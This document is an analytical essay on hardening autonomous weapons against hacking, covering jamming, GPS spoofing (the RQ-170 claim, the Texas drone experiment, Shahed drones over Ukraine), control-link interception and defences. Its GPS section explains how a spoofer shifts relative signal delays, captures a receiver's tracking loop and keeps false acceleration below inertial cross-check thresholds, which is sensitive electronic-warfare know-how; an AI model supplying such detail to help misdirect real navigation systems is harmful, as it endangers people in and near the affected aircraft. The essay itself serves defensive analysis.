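# Securing autonomous weapons against hacking, and the duty to harden them before fielding

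## What an autonomous weapon is and how an enemy can attack it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Software and sensors do work that a gunner or pilot would otherwise do, so an enemy who corrupts the software, or the signals or data it relies on, can stop the weapon, blind it or turn it on the wrong target. Engineers protect the weapon by hardening its design and testing it before fielding (when forces receive it for operational use). Lawyers and ethicists ask how much protection a state or manufacturer owes to the people a hijacked weapon could kill.

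### Autonomous and remotely piloted weapons

The definition above follows common usage. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words, and the UN expert group on these weapons, in its draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), adds that a weapon still counts when a human has set the parameters of its targets. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard" view and note that missile interceptors and even landmines have met it for decades. Narrower definitions reserve the term for machines that can change their own internal states or rewrite their own rules. Lundgren and Wood reject these because no state could test such a machine well enough to field it lawfully, and such a definition would settle the legal argument in advance.

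The broad definition requires neither artificial intelligence nor a computer, so it covers even a mechanical landmine, which cannot be hacked. The security problem arises in weapons with navigation receivers, radios, updatable code and, in some cases, image recognition trained on data.

A person steers a remotely piloted weapon, such as the American AGM-130 missile, over a data link and picks its target. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes an attack on 17 April 1999 in which the crew of an F-15E sent an AGM-130 towards a suspected radar in Serbia. The weapons officer watched through the infrared sensor in the missile's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field.

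The Harpy is a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) that hunts radars, and no person chooses the specific radar it attacks. Its crew needs only a general idea of where the enemy's radars are. The drone can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and it dives into a radar when it finds one. The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is not sharp. HARM, an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars), flies for about four and a half minutes. Scharre classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the specific radar before launch, but Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles among the weapons that the standard definition of autonomous weapons covers.

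Scharre classifies weapons by how much control a person keeps over their engagements. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for approval before each engagement. With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless someone intervenes, and with the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. This matters for security because it determines how long a corrupted weapon can keep operating. Scharre also wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", which is hard to reconcile with his own description of the Harpy and is now out of date. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports concern about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

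### Jamming, spoofing and hacking

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. The attacker gains denial and nothing more: the weapon goes without its position or its orders, but the jammer learns no secrets and issues no commands. Spoofing feeds the system false signals or data that it accepts as real. Here the gain is misdirection, and the weapon may work exactly as its designers intended while acting on a false picture of the world. Hacking means gaining unauthorised access to software, data or commands. It can yield information, such as the mission plan or the crew's position, and at worst it yields control. (An enemy who listens to an unencrypted radio link also gains information, without breaking into anything.)

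These gains roughly match the usual categories of computer security. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, defines a cyberattack as a deliberate act against the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. Theft of information is a loss of confidentiality, misdirection and hostile control are losses of integrity, and denial is a loss of availability.

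These attacks also reach the weapon in different ways. Jamming and spoofing enter through antennas that the weapon has to keep open to function. The security researcher Olejnik points out in *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* that hacking requires both a vulnerability and access to the system that contains it. What Scharre calls "behavioral hacking" requires no such access, because the enemy exploits the machine's predictable reactions. Someone who knew which radar signals attract a loitering munition could, in principle, use a decoy transmitter to draw it away.

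### One mission, from mission data to strike

A loitering munition more elaborate than the Harpy might fly by satellite navigation, keep a radio link to its crew, and find military vehicles with a camera and a trained recognition model. Military planners divide an attack into six steps, which Lundgren and Wood list as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An enemy can start interfering with the weapon well before the first step.

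Suppliers provide the drone's chips, radios and much of its code, and a supply-chain attack compromises one of those suppliers to reach the finished product. Olejnik cites the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, on incidents that may have been failed attempts to insert malicious components into critical weapons, though he notes that these remain unconfirmed. Another method is data poisoning, which targets the training data. The recognition model learns what a tank looks like from labelled images, and someone who can alter enough of them can cause it to misidentify objects without touching the drone.

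On the day of the mission, the crew connects the drone to a computer and loads the mission data: the search area, the class of target, the time limit and the conditions for breaking off. An enemy who is already inside that computer could move the boundary of the search area, and a drone that was working perfectly would then hunt in the wrong place. Software updates travel over similar connections. Scharre notes that during maintenance, malware can enter even a weapon with no radio link, and that USB sticks are notorious for carrying it. Olejnik acknowledges that isolated networks make it hard, but not impossible, for an attacker to keep reliable access. Refusing updates would leave known flaws in place, but installing them is also risky. Olejnik quotes the US Government Accountability Office as saying that a faulty patch that is a nuisance in an email system could be a catastrophe in a missile.

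After launch, the drone works out its position from satellite signals. Jamming blocks those signals, so the drone can't use them to find its position. Spoofing makes the drone calculate a false position, which again moves the search area, this time without changing the mission file. The crew uses the control link to watch the drone, redirect it or call it off. An enemy can jam this link to cut the crew off from the drone, and would gain control if the drone accepted a forged command.

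If an AGM-130 loses its link, its operator can no longer steer it. An autonomous drone can carry on without one, which is much of the reason militaries want autonomy. But a weapon with no link is not necessarily safe from hackers. Scharre argues that cutting the link closes one route of attack and makes a break-in somewhat less likely, but leaves no way to retake control after a break-in. On balance, he expects keeping the link where possible to be less risky.

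Once the weapon is over the search area, an enemy can target its sensors and its recognition model, which fail in different ways. Smoke or strong light can blind a camera. With a decoy, the camera works and accurately records a fake vehicle. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it, though it may look unremarkable to a person. Scharre describes an experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune in which neural networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Such strange errors worry him more than ordinary mistakes because operators cannot plan for a mistake they cannot imagine.

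The drone then dives at its target. A single-use munition can strike at most one wrong target, though the crew may be unable to recall others already in the air. An enemy can also attack the last of the six steps, assessment. If the link is down or the returning video is false, the crew may mistake a misdirected drone for an ordinary miss and launch another that the enemy can misdirect in the same way.

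### What hardening covers

Hardening means changing a weapon's design, code, hardware or data to make an attack harder or limit the harm it does. Preventive measures include encrypting the link, checking that commands and updates come from an authorised sender, vetting suppliers and keeping the weapon off public networks. To detect an attack, the weapon can, for instance, compare its satellite position with an estimate from onboard motion sensors and treat a sudden disagreement as a warning. Fail-safe behaviour brings the weapon to a harmless state when something goes wrong, which for a drone might mean breaking off the search and disarming. Recovery means regaining control, restoring clean software and repairing the flaw in every other weapon that has it. Olejnik argues that repairing flaws needs a standing process in which militaries encourage the search for vulnerabilities, fix what they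 find and possibly share the results with allies.

The fail-safe part determines what the drone does after losing its link. Scharre distinguishes three settings. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a human has already approved and uses no lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may pick new targets by itself. Jamming therefore stops a fail-safe drone from taking on new targets, but a fail-deadly drone continues its attack without human supervision.

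Prevention has limits because even rigorously tested software can contain errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. He puts the F-35 fighter at over 20 million lines. Even at the lower rate, 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Many of those would be useless to an attacker, but one usable error may be enough. The risk that remains after hardening and testing is called residual risk.

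### A flaw that the whole fleet shares

Scharre's central argument about the size of that residual risk starts from "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do before a person corrects it. This grows with the warhead, the ammunition on board, the area the weapon can reach, the speed at which it attacks and the delay before anyone intervenes. Because identical weapons run identical software, a flaw that lets an enemy into one probably lets the enemy into all of them, so a military has to add up the damage potential of every copy in operation. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same terrible mistake in the same way.

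Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 drones has an independent 0.1% chance of failing on a mission. The expected loss is one drone (1,000 × 0.001). The expected loss is the same if there is instead a 0.1% chance that a single shared flaw disables all 1,000 (0.001 × 1,000).

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 drone | 1 drone |
| Chance of losing none | 36.8% | 99.9% |
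| Chance of losing ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | 1 in 10<sup>3000</sup> | 1 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | about 1 drone | about 32 drones |

Real fleets fall between the columns. If *N* drones each fail with probability *p*, and the failures of any two have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number lost is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. With the numbers above, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about one drone to about ten.

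The fleet with the shared flaw also looks better in trials, because nothing goes wrong on 999 missions out of 1,000. But the 0.1% is the chance of the flaw causing an accident. An enemy who has found the flaw can choose when to use it, so that figure is a poor guide to the risk of an attack.

Shared flaws of this kind do occur. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line, and were nearly lost. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to crossing it. Because the F-22 has a pilot, the case is evidence about shared software, not about autonomy as such. Autonomy matters after such a failure, when no one is in a position to halt the weapon.

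Scharre bases that part of the argument on the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its crews could stop it between incidents, and he reasons that a fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft. He also uses the case to show why low failure rates mislead. The Defense Science Board put the possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft could lead to hundreds of errors.

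The Patriot record also weakens Scharre's argument. In the first incident a human operator approved the shot, and an Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Crews with the same training and habit of deference can share a flaw, much as copies of the same software do. Scharre accepts this, and says that a human in the loop is a safeguard only where training and culture demand real judgement.

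Variety among the machines would help too. Suppose the 1,000 drones ran ten independently written programs, 100 drones to each, and each program had a 0.1% chance of a disabling flaw. The expected loss would still be one drone, but no single flaw could disable more than 100. However, there would be ten programs to harden and maintain, and a chance of about 1% that some group fails. This assumes the groups have nothing else in common, such as the same navigation receiver. Scharre uses the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant as an example of overlooking a shared weakness. Its backup generators were meant to cover a loss of grid power, but in 2011 one earthquake cut the grid and caused a tsunami that knocked out 12 of the 13 generators.

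## False satellite signals: the RQ-170, the Texas experiment and drones over Ukraine

Drones that run different software may still depend on the same navigation signals. Most long-range drones navigate by satellite, mainly using the American Global Positioning System (GPS). An enemy who can fake those signals can misdirect every such drone in range without altering its code.

### How a receiver finds its position, and how a false signal moves it

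Each satellite broadcasts a code that carries the satellite's position and the time of transmission. The receiver compares that time with its own clock when the signal arrives, and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get a distance. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap quartz one, and light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond. A receiver clock that is off by one microsecond therefore makes every distance wrong by about 300 metres. Engineers call the measured distance a pseudorange for this reason. For satellite *i* it is

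*ρᵢ = rᵢ + cδ + εᵢ*

where *rᵢ* is the true distance, *c* the speed of light, *δ* the receiver's clock error and *εᵢ* the noise. The true distance depends on the receiver's three unknown coordinates, and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Because *δ* is the same in every equation, the receiver can solve for it along with the position.

A spoofer who adds the same delay to every signal changes the receiver's computed clock error but not its computed position. To move the position, the spoofer has to change the delays relative to one another, so that they match the pattern a receiver at the false position would measure. If the false position is 100 metres above the true one, the pseudorange of a satellite directly overhead must shrink by 100 metres, or a third of a microsecond. For a satellite 30 degrees above the horizon it must shrink by 50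 metres (100 × sin 30°), and for one on the horizon hardly at all.

Signals that follow this pattern all agree with each other. Many receivers check for errors by ignoring any satellite whose measured distance disagrees with the rest. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, testified to the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2012 that this check is useless against a competent spoofer, because there are no outliers to discard.

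The false signals also have to displace the true ones. A receiver holds a copy of each satellite's code and shifts it in time until it matches the incoming signal. The match appears as a peak, which a tracking loop follows. Humphreys explained to the hearing that, in principle, a spoofer creates a stronger, false peak on top of the real one and then moves it away, and the loop follows the false peak. Satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so overpowering them takes little energy. The civil signals are unencrypted, and anyone can look up their format. Humphreys compared them to Monopoly money, which has a detailed design but no protection against forgery.

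A cruder method starts with jamming. The receiver loses the satellites, searches for a signal, and locks on to the false one because it is the strongest. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, which relays a report in The Telegraph from May 2026, describes Russian forces using this method against Ukrainian drones. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in Britain, adds that Russian transmitters also send dates that are wrong by years or decades, which can crash the navigation software and leave the drone unable to navigate at all, as jamming usually does.

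### Iran's claim to have captured an RQ-170

In December 2011 Iranian state television showed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone that the CIA had lost. One wing was dented and banners hid the underside, but the drone was otherwise largely whole. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* carried the most detailed version of Iran's account. An unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's link to its crew, which put it on autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS data. By this account, the autopilot landed the drone at Kashmar, 140 miles inside Iran, because it calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the underside was damaged because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

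US officials blamed a malfunction, though The Christian Science Monitor noted that they could not explain how Iran had acquired the drone intact. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2011) doubted the engineer's story and quoted an unnamed US official who called it "ludicrous".

The dispute is largely about which signals the drone was using. GPS satellites broadcast both civil signals and encrypted military ones, which an enemy cannot generate without the key. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because a CIA drone should have navigated by the military signals. But they also mention a conjecture that would make Iran's account possible. If the drone's programmers had let it fall back on civil signals whenever it lost the military ones, an enemy could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the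 civil ones. The dispute remains unresolved because neither government has published the evidence that could settle it, such as the flight record or the fallback rules.

The rest of the evidence is thin. An intact airframe is consistent with a controlled landing but does not show who was in control. In September 2011, before the capture, an Iranian general claimed that his forces could redirect a GPS-guided missile. The engineer's story therefore had some precedent, but the general offered no demonstration. The engineer belonged to a team studying the captured aircraft, which does not establish that he helped bring it down.

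Outside specialists also disagreed. Robert Densmore, a former electronic warfare specialist in the US Navy, told The Christian Science Monitor that even "combat-grade" GPS was very susceptible to manipulation. *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) reports that other people with a background in GPS thought the technique was technically possible but were not confident about it.

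### The Texas experiment

Humphreys and his students asked a narrower question, whether a spoofer could take over a drone that navigates by civil GPS. They tried it on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range, in an exercise run by the Department of Homeland Security. The target was a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about 1.5 metres long that resembles those used by police forces. The university owned it and had not modified it. Its navigation software, an extended Kalman filter, combined readings from a GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer (an electronic compass) and a set of motion sensors into one running estimate.

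The helicopter hovered about 18 metres above a sandy basin, and the spoofer stood on a hilltop about 620 metres away. Shepard and colleagues report that the false signals captured the receiver instantly. The spoofer then simulated a climb, and the flight controller corrected by descending. Humphreys told the House hearing that a safety pilot took over about three metres from the ground to prevent a crash. The team concluded from this test and others at the university that it had shown short-term control of the helicopter in all three dimensions. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called this the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was feasible.

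The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter rather than GPS, but its filter used the vertical speed from GPS to predict where the helicopter would be next, and only afterwards corrected the prediction with the altimeter. The false speed was enough to bring the helicopter down. An independent sensor therefore gives less protection than it appears to if the software still uses satellite data in the same estimate.

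Once the spoofer has captured the drone's receiver, the autopilot can no longer correct its own errors, so the attacker has to steer. That requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time, modelling how its controller will react, and estimating where it is meant to go. Shepard and colleagues write that making a drone crash is not difficult with a spoofer, "but fine-grained control certainly is". This counts somewhat against the Iranian account, because anyone who landed the RQ-170 by spoofing would have needed to track an aircraft designed to evade radar.

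Michael Toscano, president of the drone industry's trade association, objected in a statement to the same hearing that the test involved a low, hovering aircraft with minimal safeguards, and that spoofing would be much harder under real conditions. He added that the team had spent four years on the software. Humphreys accepted that most people could not build such a device, but he estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could do so with a year of work, and he considered it well within the means of advanced states. The test did not show that the attack would escape notice. The false signals at White Sands were at least ten times as powerful as the real ones, and Humphreys said that a simple power sensor would have detected them. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) therefore treats overt and covert capture as separate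 problems.

### Shahed-type drones over Ukraine

Each month Russia launches thousands of Shahed-type drones, one-way attack drones of Iranian design, at Ukrainian cities. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates a person has chosen, so it does not select targets and is not an autonomous weapon. But it has the same navigation problem as one, and no other weapon has faced as much satellite spoofing.

UNIAN's *"Флеш" рассказал, как российские "Шахеды" наводятся на цель* describes how a Shahed drone flies without satellite signals, based on an October 2025 explanation by Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who later became an adviser to President Zelensky. The drone holds its last altitude by barometer and its last heading by compass, and it recalculates its course whenever a satellite signal returns, even for a moment. Jamming alone therefore leaves it flying in roughly the right direction.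 Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* reports that a weapon without satellite signals typically drifts around 2 kilometres for every 100 kilometres flown, which corresponds to a heading error of just over one degree. Feeding the drone a false position is more effective, because it then steers away from its target.

Lima, a Ukrainian system made by the company Cascade and operated by the military unit Night Watch, does both. A developer who is also a commander of that unit told Kyiv Post that Lima substitutes coordinates that are wrong by several kilometres. Dima's *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (2026), citing the news agency EFE, reports that phone maps in Kyiv sometimes place their users in Lima, Peru, during air raids. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reports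 that spoofing has caused some Shaheds to land.

It is hard to establish how many drones spoofing stops. The best monthly series for 2025 is in Anokhin (2026), *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank. Russia launched 54,538 drones that year, including decoys, and 7,263 (13.3%) hit something. The monthly hit rate rose from 3.4% in January to 17.3% in December. Anokhin gives no figure for spoofing, and calculates each month's "interceptions" as launches minus hits, so they include drones that lost their way as well as those that gunners shot down.

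According to Dima, Beskrestnov estimated that electronic warfare alone had diverted about 40% of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn 2026. The estimate covers one heavily defended city and does not separate spoofing from jamming. An earlier Ukrinform report, *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%*, cites a similar nationwide share from the Institute for the Study of War.

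Ukraine's national interception figures for 2026 look better than those for late 2025, but spoofing may have contributed little to the improvement. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung puts the share of drones intercepted in June 2026 at 90.1%, with 571 getting through. RBC-Ukraine's *Подмена координат и подавление Mesh-сетей* cites Ukraine's commander-in-chief as saying that a first line of defence, made up mainly of interceptor drones, accounted for 55% of the strike drones destroyed that month.

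The most striking claims come from people with a stake in the result. Night Watch says it neutralised 58 of the 59 Kinzhal ballistic missiles fired at the sites it protects, Interfax-Ukraine reports. The unit operates the system, and one of its commanders helped to develop it. No independent body has confirmed the number. It may still be broadly right, since a fast missile that relies on satellites for accuracy has little time to recover from a false position. But it is little evidence of how well the system works against slower drones with newer antennas.

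A diverted drone remains armed and can endanger people its operator did not target and the defender was not protecting. Dima reports that when Ukrainian interference works, Shaheds can keep flying aimlessly over Kyiv and the surrounding area instead of crashing. Mediafax describes Russian spoofing that made Ukrainian drones' receivers place them much deeper inside Russia than they were, so the drones turned west and entered NATO airspace.

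### Encryption, antennas and cameras

Encrypted signals are the strongest protection against forgery. Toscano told the House hearing that the Pentagon had required receivers that can use them in all newly acquired drones since October 2006, and Humphreys stressed that his results applied only to civil GPS. But encryption does not prevent jamming, and a receiver that falls back on civil signals when jammed loses this protection. In principle, an enemy can also record encrypted signals and rebroadcast them after a delay without decrypting them. Secret keys also have to stay out of enemy hands, which is hard to ensure with a cheap drone that may land in a field where the enemy can find it.

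Civil signals could carry a digital signature that proves their origin while leaving them open to everyone. The proposals Humphreys reviewed in 2012 allowed up to five minutes between checks of any one signal, whereas aviation needs a warning within two seconds. He also recommended receivers that compare several satellite systems, though he estimated that this makes spoofing harder only in proportion to the number of signals. Lima already attacks both GPS and its Russian counterpart, GLONASS.

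Satellites are spread across the sky, while a transmitter on the ground sits in one direction. An antenna array uses this difference by combining the signals from several small antennas so that those from a chosen direction cancel out. In theory an array of *N* elements can cancel *N* − 1 independent sources, so a sixteen-element array can cancel at most fifteen transmitters. That fits Beskrestnov's rule of thumb that the defender needs as many transmitters around the drone as its antenna has elements.

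Russia has kept adding antenna elements, going from 4 to 8, 12 and then 16 by October 2025, according to UNIAN. Interfax-Ukraine's *Presidential adviser* reports 32 on drones attacking Kyiv a year later. Beskrestnov says the race favours Russia, because adding elements to an antenna is easier than building more transmitter sites. Anokhin lists the 16-element antennas among the reasons hit rates rose in 2025, along with shorter routes, onboard cameras and the large number of launches, so the antennas' own contribution remains unknown. A member of the Night Watch unit says in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* that Lima prevents the antennas from recognising where the false signal comes from. Thomas Withington, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*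 that "any advantage you get is temporary".

A camera that compares the ground below with a stored map needs no radio signal. Mediafax describes drones that navigate this way and strike targets nearly 500 kilometres from their operators. Beskrestnov expects both sides will eventually need a method like this because each is covering its own territory with interference. But cameras, unlike GPS, do not work in all weather, as Humphreys noted. Open water, fresh snow or a bombed landscape may also offer nothing that matches the map. Ukrainian developers told RBC-Ukraine that their equipment can disrupt optical navigation too, including that of Russian cruise missiles. Someone can also deceive a camera with what it sees, which is a separate problem from navigation.

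### Why a cross-check bounds the error and does not remove it

Inertial sensors measure a drone's acceleration and rotation without using radio signals, so false satellite signals cannot affect them. Software can estimate the drone's position from these measurements and compare it with the satellite position. If the satellite position suddenly shifts two kilometres east but the inertial sensors have recorded no such movement, the software can reject the satellite position.

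A patient spoofer avoids sudden jumps. Humphreys estimated that an attacker could add a false acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² to a small drone without the cross-check noticing, because cheap inertial sensors are themselves that imprecise. Against the better sensors of a larger aircraft, the limit might be 0.1 m/s². A constant false acceleration *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after a time *t*:

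| Time | Error at 0.1 m/s² | Error at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 m | 25 m |
| 30 seconds | 45 m | 225 m |
| 60 seconds | 180 m | 900 m |

Better sensors still leave a fifth of the error. The false speed also grows, reaching 30 metres per second after a minute in the worse case, and an airspeed sensor might detect it.

Software can also sound an alarm when the total gap between the satellite and inertial positions reaches a threshold, *T*. To avoid false alarms from ordinary drift, designers have to set *T* at least as high as *D*, the most that the inertial position may have drifted from the truth. The satellite position can then be wrong by up to *T* + *D* without any warning, because it can be up to *T* from the inertial position, which can be up to *D* from the truth. With the drift that Kyiv Post reports, *D* is about 2 kilometres after 100 kilometres of flight. If *T*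 is set equal to *D*, the undetected error could reach about 4 kilometres. If the alarm sounds and the drone stops using the satellites, it still has the inertial error of up to 2 kilometres, which keeps growing.

Even this bound holds only if the inertial estimate is independent of the satellites. Often it is not, because navigation systems routinely use GPS to correct the drift of their inertial sensors. False signals corrupt those corrections, so both estimates move together and the alarm detects no gap between them. Humphreys warned that an error that builds up slowly may therefore go unnoticed, even in a crewed aircraft.

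The designers of an autonomous weapon would have to turn the bound on undetected error into a safety margin. Suppose, for illustration, that the error could reach one kilometre. The crew could then draw the search area at least one kilometre inside the zone they had checked for civilians, and the weapon could break off once its possible error exceeded that margin. Both measures would reduce the weapon's range and the number of targets it could attack. A Shahed, by contrast, flies on, armed, until a signal returns.

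Humphreys proposed a test for civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms). The navigation system would face four standard attacks in a laboratory and would pass if each attack had no effect or triggered a warning. Shepard and colleagues add that detection helps only if the drone has a suitable way to keep operating without GPS. An armed drone could pass the test by raising a warning, but its designers would still have to decide what it should do with its warhead after detecting an attack.

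## The control link: open Predator video, jamming and the move to onboard autonomy

A drone that can determine its position may still depend on a crew, which receives its video and sends it commands over a radio link. An enemy can listen to this link, jam it or try to forge messages on it. A weapon without a link avoids these attacks, but its crew cannot stop it after launch.

### Predator video on militants' laptops

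In late 2008 American troops in Iraq caught a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from Predator drones, and in July 2009 they found more on other laptops. *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that militants had regularly captured the video with software such as SkyGrabber, a $26 Russian program for intercepting other people's satellite downloads. The Predator sent its video unencrypted, so the militants could capture it without breaking into anything. The command channel had always used encryption, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier notes in *Intercepting Predator Video* (2009), and US officials had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone.

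A defence official told the Journal that the interceptions had harmed no troops and compromised no missions. That is hard to verify, because soldiers who raid an empty house cannot tell whether its occupants saw them coming in intercepted video.

Current and former officials said the government had known of the weakness since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s. Public documents support them. CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking* cites a 1999 presentation at an Air Force school stating that the Predator "is designed to operate with unencrypted data links". It also cites a 2005 CIA report that concluded a relative of Saddam Hussein had probably downloaded American drone video before the 2003 invasion. In 2002, a British engineer who scanned satellite signals for fun came across a NATO video feed from Kosovo.

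### Why the video stayed open

The officials who spoke to Gorman and colleagues gave several reasons for leaving the video unencrypted. The Pentagon had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit the weakness. Encryption would have raised the Predator's price and caused delays, and some officials feared it would slow the sharing of urgent video with other units and allies. The Air Force had also expected its new high-altitude drones to be capable of encryption, and had hoped to replace the Predator with DarkStar, a stealthier drone that the Pentagon cancelled in 1999.

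In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin suggests that leaving Predator video unencrypted may have been reasonable at first. In 1995 few devices could encrypt video, and adding one might have made the aircraft much heavier and more expensive at a time when the United States saw no major enemy. But the military then built many ground stations to the same open standard, so it could no longer upgrade quickly by the time interception became easy.

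Schneier goes further and calls leaving the video open "almost certainly the right decision", though he conceded in a comment under his essay that he lacked the information for a full analysis. He argues that encrypting the video is easier than managing the secret keys, which someone has to produce, deliver, guard and eventually destroy for each receiver. Pilots at desks in the United States can manage this, but the video also goes to soldiers and allies in the field, many without security clearances. If a key fails, a soldier loses the video when he needs it, and Schneier considers that worse than a militant happening on a random stretch of video, from which he would learn little.

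This reasoning applies to eavesdropping but not to forgery, which worried some officers on the Pentagon's Joint Staff in 2004 and 2005. According to *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004*, a second Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox News, they feared that Russia or China might feed commanders altered video that showed empty ground where there was a tank brigade. More senior members of the staff were preoccupied with roadside bombs and largely dismissed the concern. In principle, a digital signature like those proposed for civil GPS would have protected against forgery without the difficulty Schneier describes, because viewers can check it with a public key, which does not have to be kept secret.

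### A repair that took years

Each drone needed new equipment, and many of the components between drones and crews also needed upgrading in a network that was more than a decade old. Some of the manufacturer's communications technology was proprietary and did not work readily with common encryption systems. In 2009 the Air Force was still buying hundreds of Reapers, the Predator's successor, with much the same weakness.

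Some of the video travelled directly to the ground by low-power radio instead of by satellite, but it could still be intercepted from far away. A drone at height *h* is in line of sight of everything within about √(2*Rh*) on flat ground, where *R* is the Earth's radius. At 1,500 metres this distance is about 138 kilometres, and Bellovin points out that a good antenna can make up for a weak signal.

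After the story broke, an unnamed defence official called the problem "an old issue that's been addressed", according to *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (2009). But in 2012 Stars and Stripes, citing Wired, reported that over half of the Predators and Reapers were still broadcasting without encryption, and that the retrofit would not be complete across the fleet until 2014. By that schedule, the military would finish the repair more than five years after the first laptop was found, having known about the flaw for at least a decade before that discovery.

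### Jamming over Ukraine

Jamming is the main threat to the link in Ukraine, and encryption does not prevent it. Early in the war Russia placed up to ten electronic-warfare complexes along each 20 kilometres of front. These disrupted navigation and located transmitters for the artillery to hit.

The most exposed weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones. A former operator explains in War on the Rocks that the pilot wears goggles showing the view from the drone's nose and flies it into the target with up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The drone has to hear its pilot over any jammer near the target. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if both transmitters have similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to commands at the drone is

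*J*/*C* = (*P<sub>J</sub>*/*P<sub>C</sub>*) × (*d<sub>C</sub>*/*d<sub>J</sub>*)²

where *P<sub>J</sub>* and *P<sub>C</sub>* are the power of the jammer and of the crew's transmitter, and *d<sub>J</sub>* and *d<sub>C</sub>* are their distances from the drone. Suppose, for illustration, that the two are equally powerful. A drone nine kilometres from its crew and one kilometre from the jammer receives the jamming 81 times as strongly as its commands. Radios can tolerate some of this, for instance by hopping between frequencies, but the ratio worsens as the drone approaches. The drone also descends, and hills or buildings may then block the crew's signal altogether. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds, when the pilot is aiming.

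It is less clear how many drones fail for this reason, because published hit rates usually combine jamming with other causes. For example, Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) figure for Ukraine's long-range strike drones, which face both air defences and electronic warfare. Even the losses due to electronic warfare would be weak evidence about control links, since a long-range drone can fly a pre-programmed route and fail because it has lost its satellite signals.

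### Fibre-optic cable and guidance on board

One answer is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. Radio noise does not affect light in a glass fibre, and anyone trying to forge commands would need access to the cable or the control station. The pilot keeps a clear picture and can break off the attack at any moment. A drone on a cable can also wait without transmitting radio signals. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian "sleeper" drones that lie beside Ukrainian supply roads until their operators activate them.

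The cable's weight reduces the drone's payload and flight time, and the length of the spool limits its range. According to the Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a typical radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

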